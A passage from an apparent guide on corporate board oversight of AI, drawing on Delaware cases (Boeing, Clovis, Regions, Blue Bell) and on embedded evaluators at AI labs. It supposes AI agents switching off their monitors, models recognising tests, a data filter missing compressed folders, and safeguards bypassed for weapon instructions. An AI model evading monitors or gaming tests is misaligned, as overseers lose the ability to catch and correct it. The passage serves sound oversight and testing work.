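A board can appoint a director who understands AI. She is more likely to notice that a test result was reported without the number of runs, or to ask what the monitor misses. But her colleagues may stop asking questions because they assume she will, and her knowledge will go out of date quickly if she no longer works with the systems. Experience only partly protected the radiologists from error. A judge may also find it harder to believe that an expert director failed to understand a warning. It is safer to have two such directors and expect the others to be able to explain the main risks themselves.

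Directors can also rely on other people's expertise, so they don't have to redo the accountants' work. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects a director who relies in good faith on company records, reports from officers and employees, or outside advisers. The director must reasonably believe that an outside adviser is competent in the subject, and the company must have chosen the adviser with reasonable care.

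Matera stresses that this protects informed reliance, not blind reliance. A board that hands its monitoring to an AI tool and never again checks whether the tool works may get little protection. Section 141(e) refers to reports from people, so it is safer to treat an AI tool's output as part of a report that a named officer or supplier is accountable for. The section mentions only directors, so an officer or operator who is the accountable person should not assume that it covers her.

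In a useful report, the expert states what would change their mind. A director who reads "The monitor caught 80% of staged violations, and we have not tested it on agents that work together" knows what to ask next. She would not know this if the expert had written only "The monitor is adequate."

### Planted errors and audits

A company can test its human reviewers by slipping invented violations into the alerts they read. These planted cases also make violations less rare and give reviewers feedback on what they missed. People are bad at noticing things that rarely occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

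A small number of planted cases proves little. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all 30 planted violations could still miss up to about 10% of real ones.

The same method can test the whole line of reporting. The head of internal audit could add an invented incident to a week's logs and see whether it appears in the AI summary, whether the officer hears of it within the deadline, and whether the committee's chair gets the original report. At Blue Bell, this test might have shown that positive listeria results stopped at management. The company could also test the accountable person by occasionally giving her a wrong recommendation and checking whether she rejects it, or by asking her to write down her decision on a few cases before she sees the AI's recommendation.

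Staff should know that tests happen but not when. Someone must be able to cancel a test before a false alarm locks a real customer's account. Reviewers may learn what the planted cases look like, just as models can learn to recognise tests.

An independent auditor can look for failures that nobody thought to plant, and has less reason to protect the managers. But an audit, including the yearly ones that Illinois will require, is limited by what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only that a person signed off every alert would approve of a reviewer who signs without reading. Caremark's auditor found no material weakness in the company's controls the year before the company was indicted. The accountable person should ask the auditor to redo some of the reviewers' decisions from the original logs and report how often the results differ.

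### Evaluators who work inside the company

An ordinary audit or test before release shows an outsider only part of what an AI developer does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator needs to be inside the company to see how it uses its models and whether its procedures work.

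Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving independent evaluators access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gave a team from the nonprofit METR "employee-like access" in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, who had company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

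OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations. Their jobs are narrower, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is looking for signs that models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

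The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms differ in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, for four months | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts, for six weeks |
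| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | One report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Preset categories, and Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
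| What the evaluator may say about the limits | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions or a refused confirmation affect its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Source | EconoTimes; METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | Mowshowitz; Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) | Transluce |

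METR has the widest access of the three. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complained that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact Apollo's team, but Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

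An operator may mention a problem only in a team's chat channel, and an assessor who has the formal records but no Slack access will miss it.

OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay in publication is reasonable if a finding would help attackers. The board should still receive the report without delay, because its members need to know about a fault before managers have fixed it.

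METR's first results show both the value and the limits of deep access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A board needs to hear about this kind of disagreement because managers had a reason to prefer the more reassuring interpretation.

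Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative about risk, to avoid helping other developers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier and much lighter review, had no redactions, although its terms were worse. It was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Evaluators who see more confidential material will have more to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

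Directors don't have to accept the redacted version, because the board may see the company's secrets. In the clearest arrangement of this kind, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Managers at Boeing and Teligent would have had less control over what directors saw if an outside inspector had sent findings straight to a board committee.

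EconoTimes's account of METR's terms mentions no such report to Anthropic's board. Anthropic's directors can read what METR publishes, like anyone else, and could ask for the rest. To avoid relying on directors to ask, a company can require in the evaluator's contract that the full report go to a board committee the same day it goes to managers.

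## Recognising a red flag and responding to it

A director who receives every report in full still has to decide which parts call for action. Delaware judges use the term "red flag" for a warning so serious that directors who knowingly ignore it act in bad faith. Most warnings that reach a board are milder. Judge Morgan Zurn had let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes. In August 2026 she had to decide which kind of warning the board had received before a third accident, and this time she dismissed the case.

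### Boeing's missing bolts

Boeing had rebuilt its oversight after the crashes. In a settlement with shareholders that the court approved in March 2022, it committed to having an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and different people as chair and chief executive. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about every six weeks (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting.

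The committee received regular reports on known manufacturing risks, repairs to earlier mistakes and the programme through which employees could raise concerns. It also received reports on recent incidents, and the aim was for directors to hear of a serious one within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. The board's audit committee got a yearly report on legal compliance. Managers also told the directors that they were hiding debris on aircraft to see whether inspectors found it, which is the same technique as planting false violations among an AI monitor's alerts.

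On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX had just reached 15,000 feet when its door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, flew off. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. The plane's body had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To repair them, Boeing's workers opened the plug by removing the four bolts that held it in place. They replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and the workers closed this one without an inspection or any record that they had removed the bolts. The FAA later listed 97 alleged breaches of its rules.

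The shareholders argued that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags, and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports the board had received. Zurn found that none of these reports was a red flag.

Many of the warnings were about business risk. The directors knew that the workforce was inexperienced after the pandemic, that suppliers were sending defective parts and that staff were doing some jobs out of sequence. These problems made mistakes more likely but were not illegal.

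The directors had also seen the 2022 and 2023 compliance reports, which mentioned letters of investigation and formal actions from the FAA but apparently did not give the subject of each letter. The shareholders used a later plea agreement to argue that some of the FAA's actions concerned records of parts that workers had removed from aircraft. That would have been the most relevant warning, since workers had removed the missing bolts without a record. Zurn held that it did not count because the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the letters were about.

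The directors did know about problems with "stamping", in which workers certify that they have finished a manufacturing step. Managers reported in both years that some workers were stamping incorrectly. They described new training, simpler instructions and studies of the cause, but by 2023 the problem had been "steady" for two years and their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn regarded this as a continuing risk that managers were working on, and saw no sign that the board needed to step in.

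She rejected other warnings because the shareholders had not connected them to the accident. These included debris left in aircraft, poor control of tools, unapproved parts and alleged retaliation against employees who act as safety inspectors. She wrote that the complaint described "yellow flags" at best.

The shareholders also claimed that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. But managers delayed the targets when problems arose. In April 2022 they planned to build 38 planes a month by the end of the year, and in December they moved that goal to mid-2023. Zurn thought the delays were evidence that the directors had acted in good faith.

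### What makes a flag red

Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, draw four requirements from the ruling:

- The warning shows a need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty.
- The directors actually saw it.
- It points to misconduct closely related to the harm that followed.
- It concerns more than a routine business risk.

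Zurn also adopted a line from the defendants' brief, that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." She worried that shareholders would otherwise use thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. A board that expected this would be safer asking for fewer reports.

An accountable person has to adapt the list before using it. She can't compare a warning with a harm that hasn't happened yet, so she should ask what would follow if the warning were true and she did nothing. She also shouldn't take comfort from the requirement that directors saw the warning. Not knowing what the FAA's letters were about helped Boeing's directors in court, but it didn't protect the passengers. If a regulator writes to the company about an AI agent, she should ask what the letter is about.

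The last requirement is not fully settled. Zurn quotes one earlier decision under which a red flag may show that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", meaning serious harm to the company, and another under which the risk must be an obvious breach of the law. The difference matters for AI agents because much of the damage they could do would not break any AI-specific law.

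### Boards that saw the warning

Clovis Oncology had no products on sale in 2014, and its best prospect was a lung cancer drug. It measured the drug's success by the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Under the trial's rules, a patient counted only if a second scan confirmed the shrinkage. *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) describes what the directors saw, according to the shareholders. In June 2014 managers showed them a rate of 58% and told them it would improve "as patients get to their second and third scans", so the figure included patients who had not yet had a second scan. Another presentation that year labelled the drug's rate "Unconfirmed", and in December managers warned that the rate could fall below 50%.

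The directors still signed an annual report that repeated the inflated figures, and in July 2015 they signed a share prospectus that gave the rate as 60%. That November, seventeen months after the June meeting, the company disclosed that the confirmed rate was as low as 28–34%, and its shares immediately lost 70% of their value.

According to WilmerHale's *Another Reminder from Delaware About the Duty of Oversight* (2019), the directors argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed results as interim figures, but the judge could not settle that dispute so early in the case. One director was a Harvard medical professor who had led clinical trials, so at least one board member very likely understood the word "unconfirmed". Clovis had a working reporting system, which had given the directors the information they needed to correct the public figure.

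AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, had a subsidiary that filled syringes with cancer drugs, partly from the small surplus left in each vial. Part of the company later pleaded guilty to a federal offence. Shareholders alleged that the directors and officers had turned a blind eye to the business (Reynolds, 2020, *Chancery Explains How AmerisourceBergen Plaintiffs' Caremark Claim Passed Pre-Suit Demand Test*). Vice Chancellor Glasscock, who would dismiss the SolarWinds suit two years later, let this suit, *Teamsters v. Chou*, proceed. *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, by Weinstein, Richter and Ranga, notes that the company had hired a law firm after one warning, but the board did not record what the firm found or what the directors did about it.

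**Regions Bank** charged overdraft fees from August 2018 to July 2021 to customers who had enough money in their accounts when they bought something. The bank approved the purchase but settled it later, when other payments might have emptied the account. In November 2019 the bank's former deputy general counsel, Jeffrey Lee, sent a draft legal complaint explaining why the fees were illegal. He alleged that the bank had dismissed him for raising the matter, and that executives wanted to keep the fees until they could replace the income.

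In *Brewer v. Turner*, McCormick (2025) sorted the warnings much as Zurn later did. Letters from two senators did not count as red flags, because neither accused the bank of breaking the law. A Federal Reserve bulletin about such fees probably did not count by itself. Lee's complaint did, because it was detailed and finding legal risks had been his job. Weinstein and her co-authors note that judges have often refused to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, since an accusation does not prove wrongdoing. The bank's defenders also had reasons to doubt Lee's complaint, since he was also complaining that the bank had passed him over for promotion in favour of a woman, and the chief executive thought he created problems. McCormick said these points might win at trial but could not end the case before then.

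The bank responded to Lee's complaint by hiring a law firm, which reported to the audit committee in December 2019. That month the committee's chair told the board that the bank would change its practices within 14 to 18 months, so even on schedule it would keep charging illegal fees for more than a year. It stopped charging them about 20 months after Lee's complaint, roughly a month later than planned. The federal consumer regulator found that Regions could have stopped sooner, and had waited while it looked for other income to replace the fees. Regions denied these findings when it settled. McCormick held that knowingly delaying the end of an illegal practice "supports an inference of bad faith".

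McCormick also dismissed the claims against four directors who had left the board before Lee's complaint arrived, because they never saw the warning and so could not have consciously ignored it.

**eXp World Holdings** is an online estate agency whose agents earn money from sales made by people they recruit. Shareholders allege that two of its leading agents drugged and sexually assaulted colleagues at company events, and that some directors profited from those agents' sales. This account comes from the complaint, as set out by McCormick (2026) in *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*. In September 2020 one woman's Facebook post about being drugged drew hundreds of comments, seven of them from other women who described similar experiences. The next month an agent sent three executives, one of whom was also a director, an eleven-page memorandum describing at least seven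 incidents.

The directors accept that the board knew by April 2022. That month another agent emailed several of them, and a fellow director sent the rest of the board seven recommendations based on the advice of the company's outside lawyers. The most important was an independent investigation. The board adopted none of the seven. Instead, it set up an internal investigation led by two people who had helped reject the agent's request to leave the recruitment line of the man she accused. The compliance committee's minutes for May 2022 list her report as a "Policy Exception Request", with a note of the possible cost to other agents.

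The company had ended one of the accused men's contracts in 2020 but kept paying him. It suspended the other in February 2023, the day after four agents sued and ten months after the April warnings. McCormick thought these responses were weak enough to suggest bad faith. She called the efforts arguably "nominal, tainted by deliberate heel-dragging" and accompanied by concealment.

| | What the directors saw | What happened next | How long the problem continued |
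|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Repeated stamping errors, with managers' plans for reducing them | Managers tried several remedies, with no clear improvement | At least 2021 to 2023 |
| Clovis | Drug results that broke the trial's own rules | Directors signed documents with inflated figures | 17 months |
| Regions | A detailed complaint from a former company lawyer | The bank hired a law firm and planned a slow change | About 20 months |
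| eXp | Reports of drugging and assault, and another director's recommendations | Employees investigated, but the board changed no policy | 10 months after April 2022 |

The reason for the delay mattered more to the rulings than its length. Boeing's stamping problem lasted at least as long as any of the others, but the company's managers were trying to solve it, whereas Regions had allegedly continued an illegal practice to protect its income.

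McCormick also listed boards that responded well enough. The camera company GoPro recalled a faulty product within days of videos showing the defect. McDonald's board acted within a month of learning about sexual harassment. Another company resolved unlawful billing within months of learning of a whistleblower's suit. No single deadline would suit all three cases, but in each one the board's response began to change something soon after the board learned of the problem.

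### Does the Boeing ruling reward paperwork?

One could object that Boeing's directors won because they received so many reports, even though the reports had not solved the problem. Stamping errors had not fallen in two years, and investigators later blamed the accident on mistakes symptomatic of "systemic nonconformance issues". The ruling might also encourage managers to bury a serious warning among dozens of moderate ones, or to mention a regulator's letter without saying what it was about.

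The usual reply is that courts judge directors' good faith, not their success. Unlike a judge looking back, the directors did not know which of several hundred warnings would precede the accident. If they could lose their savings because an honest attempt to fix a fault failed, they would have a strong reason to avoid finding out about faults. Clovis also shows that extensive reporting doesn't protect a board. The company's directors spent hours discussing the drug, and the case went ahead because of what they had learned.

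This reply is convincing about the stamping errors, since managers kept trying to fix them and told the board when their efforts failed. It is weaker about the FAA's letters. The directors could have asked about the matters the letters covered, though the ruling gives them little legal reason to. The law can excuse their failure to ask as a lapse of care, but anyone who wants to prevent accidents should not follow their example.

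Yim and colleagues think the ruling takes a narrower view of directors' liability than other recent decisions, though they add that Boeing's facts were better than those at Regions. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Boeing's lawyers Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley conclude that boards should keep records of investigations and follow-up.

An accountable person can avoid most of the weakness by giving each yellow flag an owner, a target and a date. If Boeing had set a target of halving stamping errors by the end of 2022, the directors would have seen in January that managers had missed it, and would have had to decide whether to slow production until the errors fell. If there is no target, managers can report the same problem and effort every quarter without anyone having to make a decision.

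### Five signals from AI systems

No Delaware court appears to have applied the red-flag test to an AI agent, so the middle column of this table is a prediction. The right-hand column is stricter because the accountable person is trying to prevent harm as well as avoid liability.

| Signal | In court | For the accountable person |
|---|---|---|
| A rise in blocked actions | Probably yellow | Yellow, unless one dangerous kind of action has become more frequent |
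| A staff warning about one named safeguard | Could be red, especially if the law requires the safeguard | Red until someone has tested the safeguard |
| An outside evaluator's adverse finding | Depends on how specific it is and whether a law applies | Red if a safeguard failed, yellow if experts disagree |
| A missed legal reporting deadline | Probably red if directors know and let the breach continue | Red |
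| A repeat of an incident declared fixed | Probably red if the incident broke the law, otherwise uncertain | Red |

Suppose a monitor blocked 40 unauthorised actions in May and 120 in June. If the agents also did three times as much work, the rate of blocked actions has not changed. If they did only a fifth more, the rate is two and a half times as high, and someone should find out why. The agents may not be behaving worse, because the company may have improved the monitor. Boeing's reports on debris similarly showed that inspectors were finding it.

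However, the accountable person can also use the number of blocked actions to estimate how many got through. If the monitor catches 80% of unauthorised actions and blocked 120, it missed about 30. The accountable person should treat the rise as a red flag if those 30 could do serious, permanent harm, or if the agents are increasingly trying to switch off the monitor.

A staff warning deserves more weight if it is specific and comes from someone whose job is to know. Nobody can test "I'm worried about safety." But suppose a security engineer writes that the filter meant to stop an agent from sending customer files outside the company does not look inside compressed folders. Like Lee's complaint, this warning names the fault and explains how it works. The engineer may be wrong or may resent a manager, but a colleague can check the claim in an hour by asking the agent to send a harmless compressed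 file, so there is little reason to spend that time discussing the engineer's motives.

If the filter is part of a large frontier developer's published safety framework, a confirmed fault might be a breach of California law, which would make the warning more like the one at Regions. Otherwise a court might treat the fault as a business risk, even though the customers' files would be just as exposed.

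Some findings from outside evaluators are red flags, and others are less serious. If an evaluator got instructions for making a weapon past a model's safeguards in 12 of 20 attempts, that would be a red flag, because the safeguard failed and the possible harm is severe. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold was closer to a yellow flag, because both thought the catastrophic risks were low. It still called for a decision, because a company sets such a threshold so that it will act before the risk becomes high. The accountable person should ask the evaluator what result would change its view, and set a date for getting that result.

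A missed legal reporting deadline needs less interpretation. From January 2027, a large frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident on Monday morning will have until Thursday morning to report it to New York. Reporting it on Friday would break the law even if the incident did no harm. One late report would not prove bad faith, particularly if the company sent it as soon as someone noticed it was overdue. But directors who learned on Thursday that the report was late, and agreed to wait another month until after a product launch, would be repeating what Regions allegedly did.

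A missed deadline is also a warning that internal reporting may not be working. If the accountable person also heard about the incident late, there may be other incidents that haven't been reported to her yet, so she should ask staff to look for them.

**When the same incident happens again** after somebody declared it fixed, the accountable person learns that the fault is still there and that someone misjudged the repair or did not check it. Boeing's stamping errors also continued, but its managers had told the directors that the problem was not solved. If an agent turns off its monitor in March, and does so again in May after engineers have reported a permanent repair, the accountable person has a reason to distrust the same team's other repairs. The second incident also removes any doubt about whether she knew of the risk.

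Two or more yellow flags can add up to a red one. At Regions, the Federal Reserve's bulletin was a stronger warning once the directors also had Lee's complaint. If blocked attempts to reach outside websites double in the same month that an engineer questions the web filter, the accountable person should consider the two together. She can do that only if both go to the same person or committee.

### A procedure for responding

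The accountable person should agree the procedure before she needs it, because by then everyone will be short of time and some people will have something to lose. These five steps would have prevented most of the failures described above.

1. **Who decides.** A named person, with a deputy, decides what to do about each suspected red flag. If the warning concerns that person's own conduct or income, it goes to someone more senior or to an independent director.
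2. **By when.** The decision-maker makes a first decision within 24 hours, or sooner if the agent can do permanent harm in that time. The same decision sets dates for finding the cause and for completing the repair.
3. **What stops meanwhile.** The agent loses the permission that the warning concerns. It gets the permission back only when the decision-maker says so in writing.
4. **What the company records.** The record contains the original warning, who saw it and when, the decision, the reasons for any delay, and what happened afterwards.
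5. **Who confirms the fix.** Someone who did not make the repair tests it, then tests it again after a few weeks of normal use.

The 24-hour limit comes from good practice, not from a court ruling. Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the door-plug accident and twice more in the following week, and it visited the factory within two weeks. A first decision can be provisional. For example, the decision-maker can take away an agent's access to payments before knowing why the agent is behaving strangely.

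Stopping is usually the hardest step because it costs money at once, while the harm is still uncertain. The company should immediately end any activity by the agent that it knows to be illegal, and managers can look for replacement income afterwards. If the law is unclear, the company should set a deadline for a lawyer's answer and restrict the agent until then. It need not always switch the whole agent off. For example, suddenly stopping an agent that schedules hospital appointments could hurt patients, so the hospital might let it suggest appointments for staff to confirm. Somebody has to plan and practise that arrangement beforehand.

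The decision-maker should also settle what happens if a deadline passes. If engineers have not found the cause by Friday, the agent's permission should stay suspended. If it were restored automatically, anyone who wanted the agent to have access again would have a reason to slow the investigation.

A board needs to think about what it records because lawyers' advice is often confidential. Regions blacked out most of its law firm's memorandum before giving it to the shareholder, so the directors could not use the contents to show that they had followed good advice. Weinstein and her co-authors recommend that minutes record that the board received, considered and acted on such a report. A company can also record the action separately from the advice, for example "the agent lost access to customer files at 4.10 p.m. on Tuesday". Full records may also help a shareholder, as Clovis's slides did.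 A board that has responded honestly should usually accept that risk, because a judge may infer that it did nothing if its minutes don't mention a response.

The record should include the original warning because a summary can obscure what the warning was about. At eXp, anyone who read only the heading "Policy Exception Request" would have thought the committee was discussing an agent's pay.

**Confirming the repair** matters because a repair can create a new fault. Boeing's workers fixed the rivets, but the plane lost its door plug because nobody checked whether they had put everything else back. Engineers repairing an AI agent may likewise switch off a monitor or widen the agent's permissions while they work. The person who confirms the repair should therefore compare the whole set-up with its state before the work began. They should also explain the changes to whoever raised the warning,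 who often knows the fault best, and ask whether the changes deal with the problem.

Here is how the procedure might work for the refund agent. At 6 p.m. on a Tuesday, the head of customer operations and the finance department receive an automatic message that 23 refunds that day had no matching purchase. This is over the limit of 20 she approved in advance, so she doesn't have to debate whether it is serious. By 7 p.m. she has taken away the agent's power to pay refunds. It can still prepare them, and her staff approve the ones that match a purchase.

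On Wednesday finance searches the past three months of payment records for similar cases. By Friday the engineers have found that the agent accepts edited pictures of receipts as proof of purchase, and they change it to check the sales database instead. Finance then sends the agent 50 test requests with false receipts, and it refuses them all. By the rule of three, it could still be accepting up to about 6% of such requests. She therefore lets the agent pay only refunds under $30 for the next month, while finance checks every one against the sales database. If refunds with no matching sale appear again, her own manager takes over the decision, because she declared the problem fixed.

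## How the cases ended and what the outcomes show

No director of a public company appears to have lost an oversight case at trial in Delaware since Allen announced the duty in 1996. But Boeing, Meta and the drug distributor Cencora have each recovered more than $100 million from such suits, because directors often settle once a judge lets a case proceed.

### Surviving, settling and winning

A shareholder who survives a motion to dismiss can demand emails and question directors under oath. This is expensive and often embarrassing, so both sides have reasons to settle. Surviving the motion doesn't prove the shareholder's claims, and a settlement usually includes no admission of wrongdoing, so only a judgment after a trial would establish that the directors had acted in bad faith.

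A case that survives one motion can still fail at the next. In January 2023 Laster let the claim against McDonald's former head of human resources go ahead, but in March he dismissed the suit. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) explains that the board had tried to repair the company's culture. Defendants in the same case can also get different results. Sidley notes that at Teligent, red-flag claims survived against two officers but not against the directors.

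The table below lists the year of the main ruling, or of the trial if there was one. Most of its information about what the boards knew comes from complaints that have not been tested at trial.

| Company and year | Risk | What reached the board | Stage reached | Result and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caremark, 1996 | Kickbacks to doctors | Advice that the contracts were lawful but open to challenge | Settled before trial | A compliance committee, but no money |
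| AmSouth, 2006 | Money laundering | Yearly compliance presentations, but no warnings | Dismissed | Nothing |
| Clovis, 2019 | Inflated drug-trial results | Figures that included unconfirmed results | Survived dismissal | No trial |
| Kandi, 2020 | Insider deals | Notice of weak financial controls | Survived dismissal | No trial |
| Boeing, 2021 | Two 737 MAX crashes | Very little about aircraft safety before the first crash | Survived dismissal, then settled | $237.5 million |
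| SolarWinds, 2022 | Hacking | One briefing to a committee | Dismissed | Nothing |
| McDonald's, 2023 | Sexual harassment | Reports of harassment, on which the board acted | Dismissed | Nothing |
| Cencora, 2023 | Opioid shipments | Alleged signs of suspiciously large shipments | Survived dismissal, then settled | $111 million |
| Meta, 2025 | Users' privacy | Alleged warnings of repeated violations | Settled during trial | $190 million |
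| Teligent, 2025 | Violations at a drug plant | Whatever managers chose to mention | Survived dismissal in part | Still pending in August 2026 |
| Regions Bank, 2025 | Illegal overdraft fees | A former company lawyer's detailed complaint | Survived dismissal | No trial so far |
| Blue Bell, 2026 | Listeria | Good news about food safety, but not the positive tests | Full trial | No judgment by early December 2026 |
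| eXp, 2026 | Sexual assault | Reports of assaults and a fellow director's recommendations | Survived dismissal | No trial so far |
| Boeing, 2026 | A door plug with no bolts | Frequent reports on known manufacturing problems | Dismissed | Nothing |

Press reports at the time said that the directors' insurers would pay the $237.5 million to Boeing. That was at most about 1.2% of what Boeing thought the 737 MAX crisis had cost it. (Cencora is the company formerly called AmerisourceBergen, but its $111 million settlement ended a suit about opioids, not the one about syringes.)

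### The Meta trial

In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to get users' permission before sharing their data. An outside developer later collected data on millions of users without their consent, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used it. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the agreement.

Pension funds accused Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, of leading the company to violate the 2012 order. They also accused the board of failing to monitor compliance and Zuckerberg of insider trading (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*). They argued that the directors had made the company overpay the FTC so that Zuckerberg would not have to pay anything himself.

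The Meta trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was scheduled to last eight days. The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified. The terms stayed secret until November, when a court filing showed that the directors' insurance would pay Meta $190 million, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Meta denied wrongdoing but also promised stricter privacy monitoring, stronger protection for employees who report privacy problems, and a code of conduct for directors. *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported the court's approval in April.

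The $190 million payment was about 2.7% of the $7 billion that Insurance Journal gives as the minimum claim, or 2.4% of the $8 billion figure in Yehonatan Shiman's September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. These percentages don't measure the shareholders' chance of winning. The available insurance may have limited what they could realistically collect. The payment also settled the claims about insider trading and the FTC fine, and nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of it was for the oversight claim.

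The shareholders' lawyers at Scott+Scott say in *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta* that the case sent "a clear message" to the most powerful directors. But directors might equally have noticed that the insurers paid and that Zuckerberg never had to testify.

### The Blue Bell trial

Blue Bell's directors went through a full trial. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit in 2019, and the company then appointed a special litigation committee with authority to decide how the company should handle the claims. In September 2023, at the committee's request, the court made Blue Bell a plaintiff against its current and former directors. The committee returned control of the suit to the shareholder's side in April 2024. Jack Marchand, who had brought the suit, had died by then, and his estate took over. Frank Favia, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, told Bloomberg Law that the committee's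 involvement strengthened the plaintiff's position.

The directors nearly avoided trial because of an older settlement. Investors in the partnership that runs the ice-cream business had brought a related suit, which settled in 2020 for $60 million, made up of $15 million in cash, payable over two years, and the cancellation of a $45.2 million loan to the partnership (Pusey, 2020, *Blue Bell Settles Investor Lawsuit for $60M*). In early 2025 the directors said they had just discovered that the wording of this settlement also released them from Marchand's claims. In December 2025 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook refused to end the case on that basis. He noted that Marchand's company, Blue Bell Creameries U.S.A., had funded the earlier settlement and received no money from it, and that nobody had mentioned its effect on Marchand's suit at the time.

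The trial began on 24 February 2026. Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports on food safety. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports that he described twice-weekly staff and production meetings and monthly board meetings with detailed minutes. He had earlier pleaded guilty to a federal misdemeanour over the outbreak and paid a fine.

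Andy Kollman, the vice-president of operations, gave more damaging evidence. He was the quality control manager at the time of the outbreak. He began testing finished products after the US Army, an important customer, complained about raised levels of coliform bacteria, which can be a sign of poor sanitation. In 2011 the company found possible listeria in some of the products. Kollman testified that the chief executive stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). Cook pressed the company's leaders on what they knew about the risk, when they knew it and what they did (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026)).

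Both men could be telling the truth, because a board might read every inspection report and still not know about a test that the chief executive had cancelled. Similarly, if a manager halts an evaluation of an AI agent after the first worrying result, the remaining reports may look normal. An accountable person should therefore ask for a list of cancelled tests as well as failed ones.

The trial ended in late March after expert testimony. The court does not appear to have published a judgment by early December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win, though the testimony about Blue Bell's reporting system, "or lack thereof", had surprised the court. If Cook writes a full opinion, it could show for the first time what evidence proves bad faith and how closely a plaintiff must connect the board's failure to the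 harm.

### How often shareholders get that far

Lawyers disagree about how many early oversight cases survived a motion to dismiss. Skadden's *Delaware Courts Examine Caremark After Marchand and Clovis* (2020) describes the Blue Bell ruling and Slights's ruling on Clovis as the first in more than two decades to let oversight claims past that stage. Pollman's *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019) refers to "a small handful" of survivors. The two may define oversight cases differently. Some suits accuse directors of knowingly breaking the law, which is close to ignoring a red flag, and including those suits gives a higher count.

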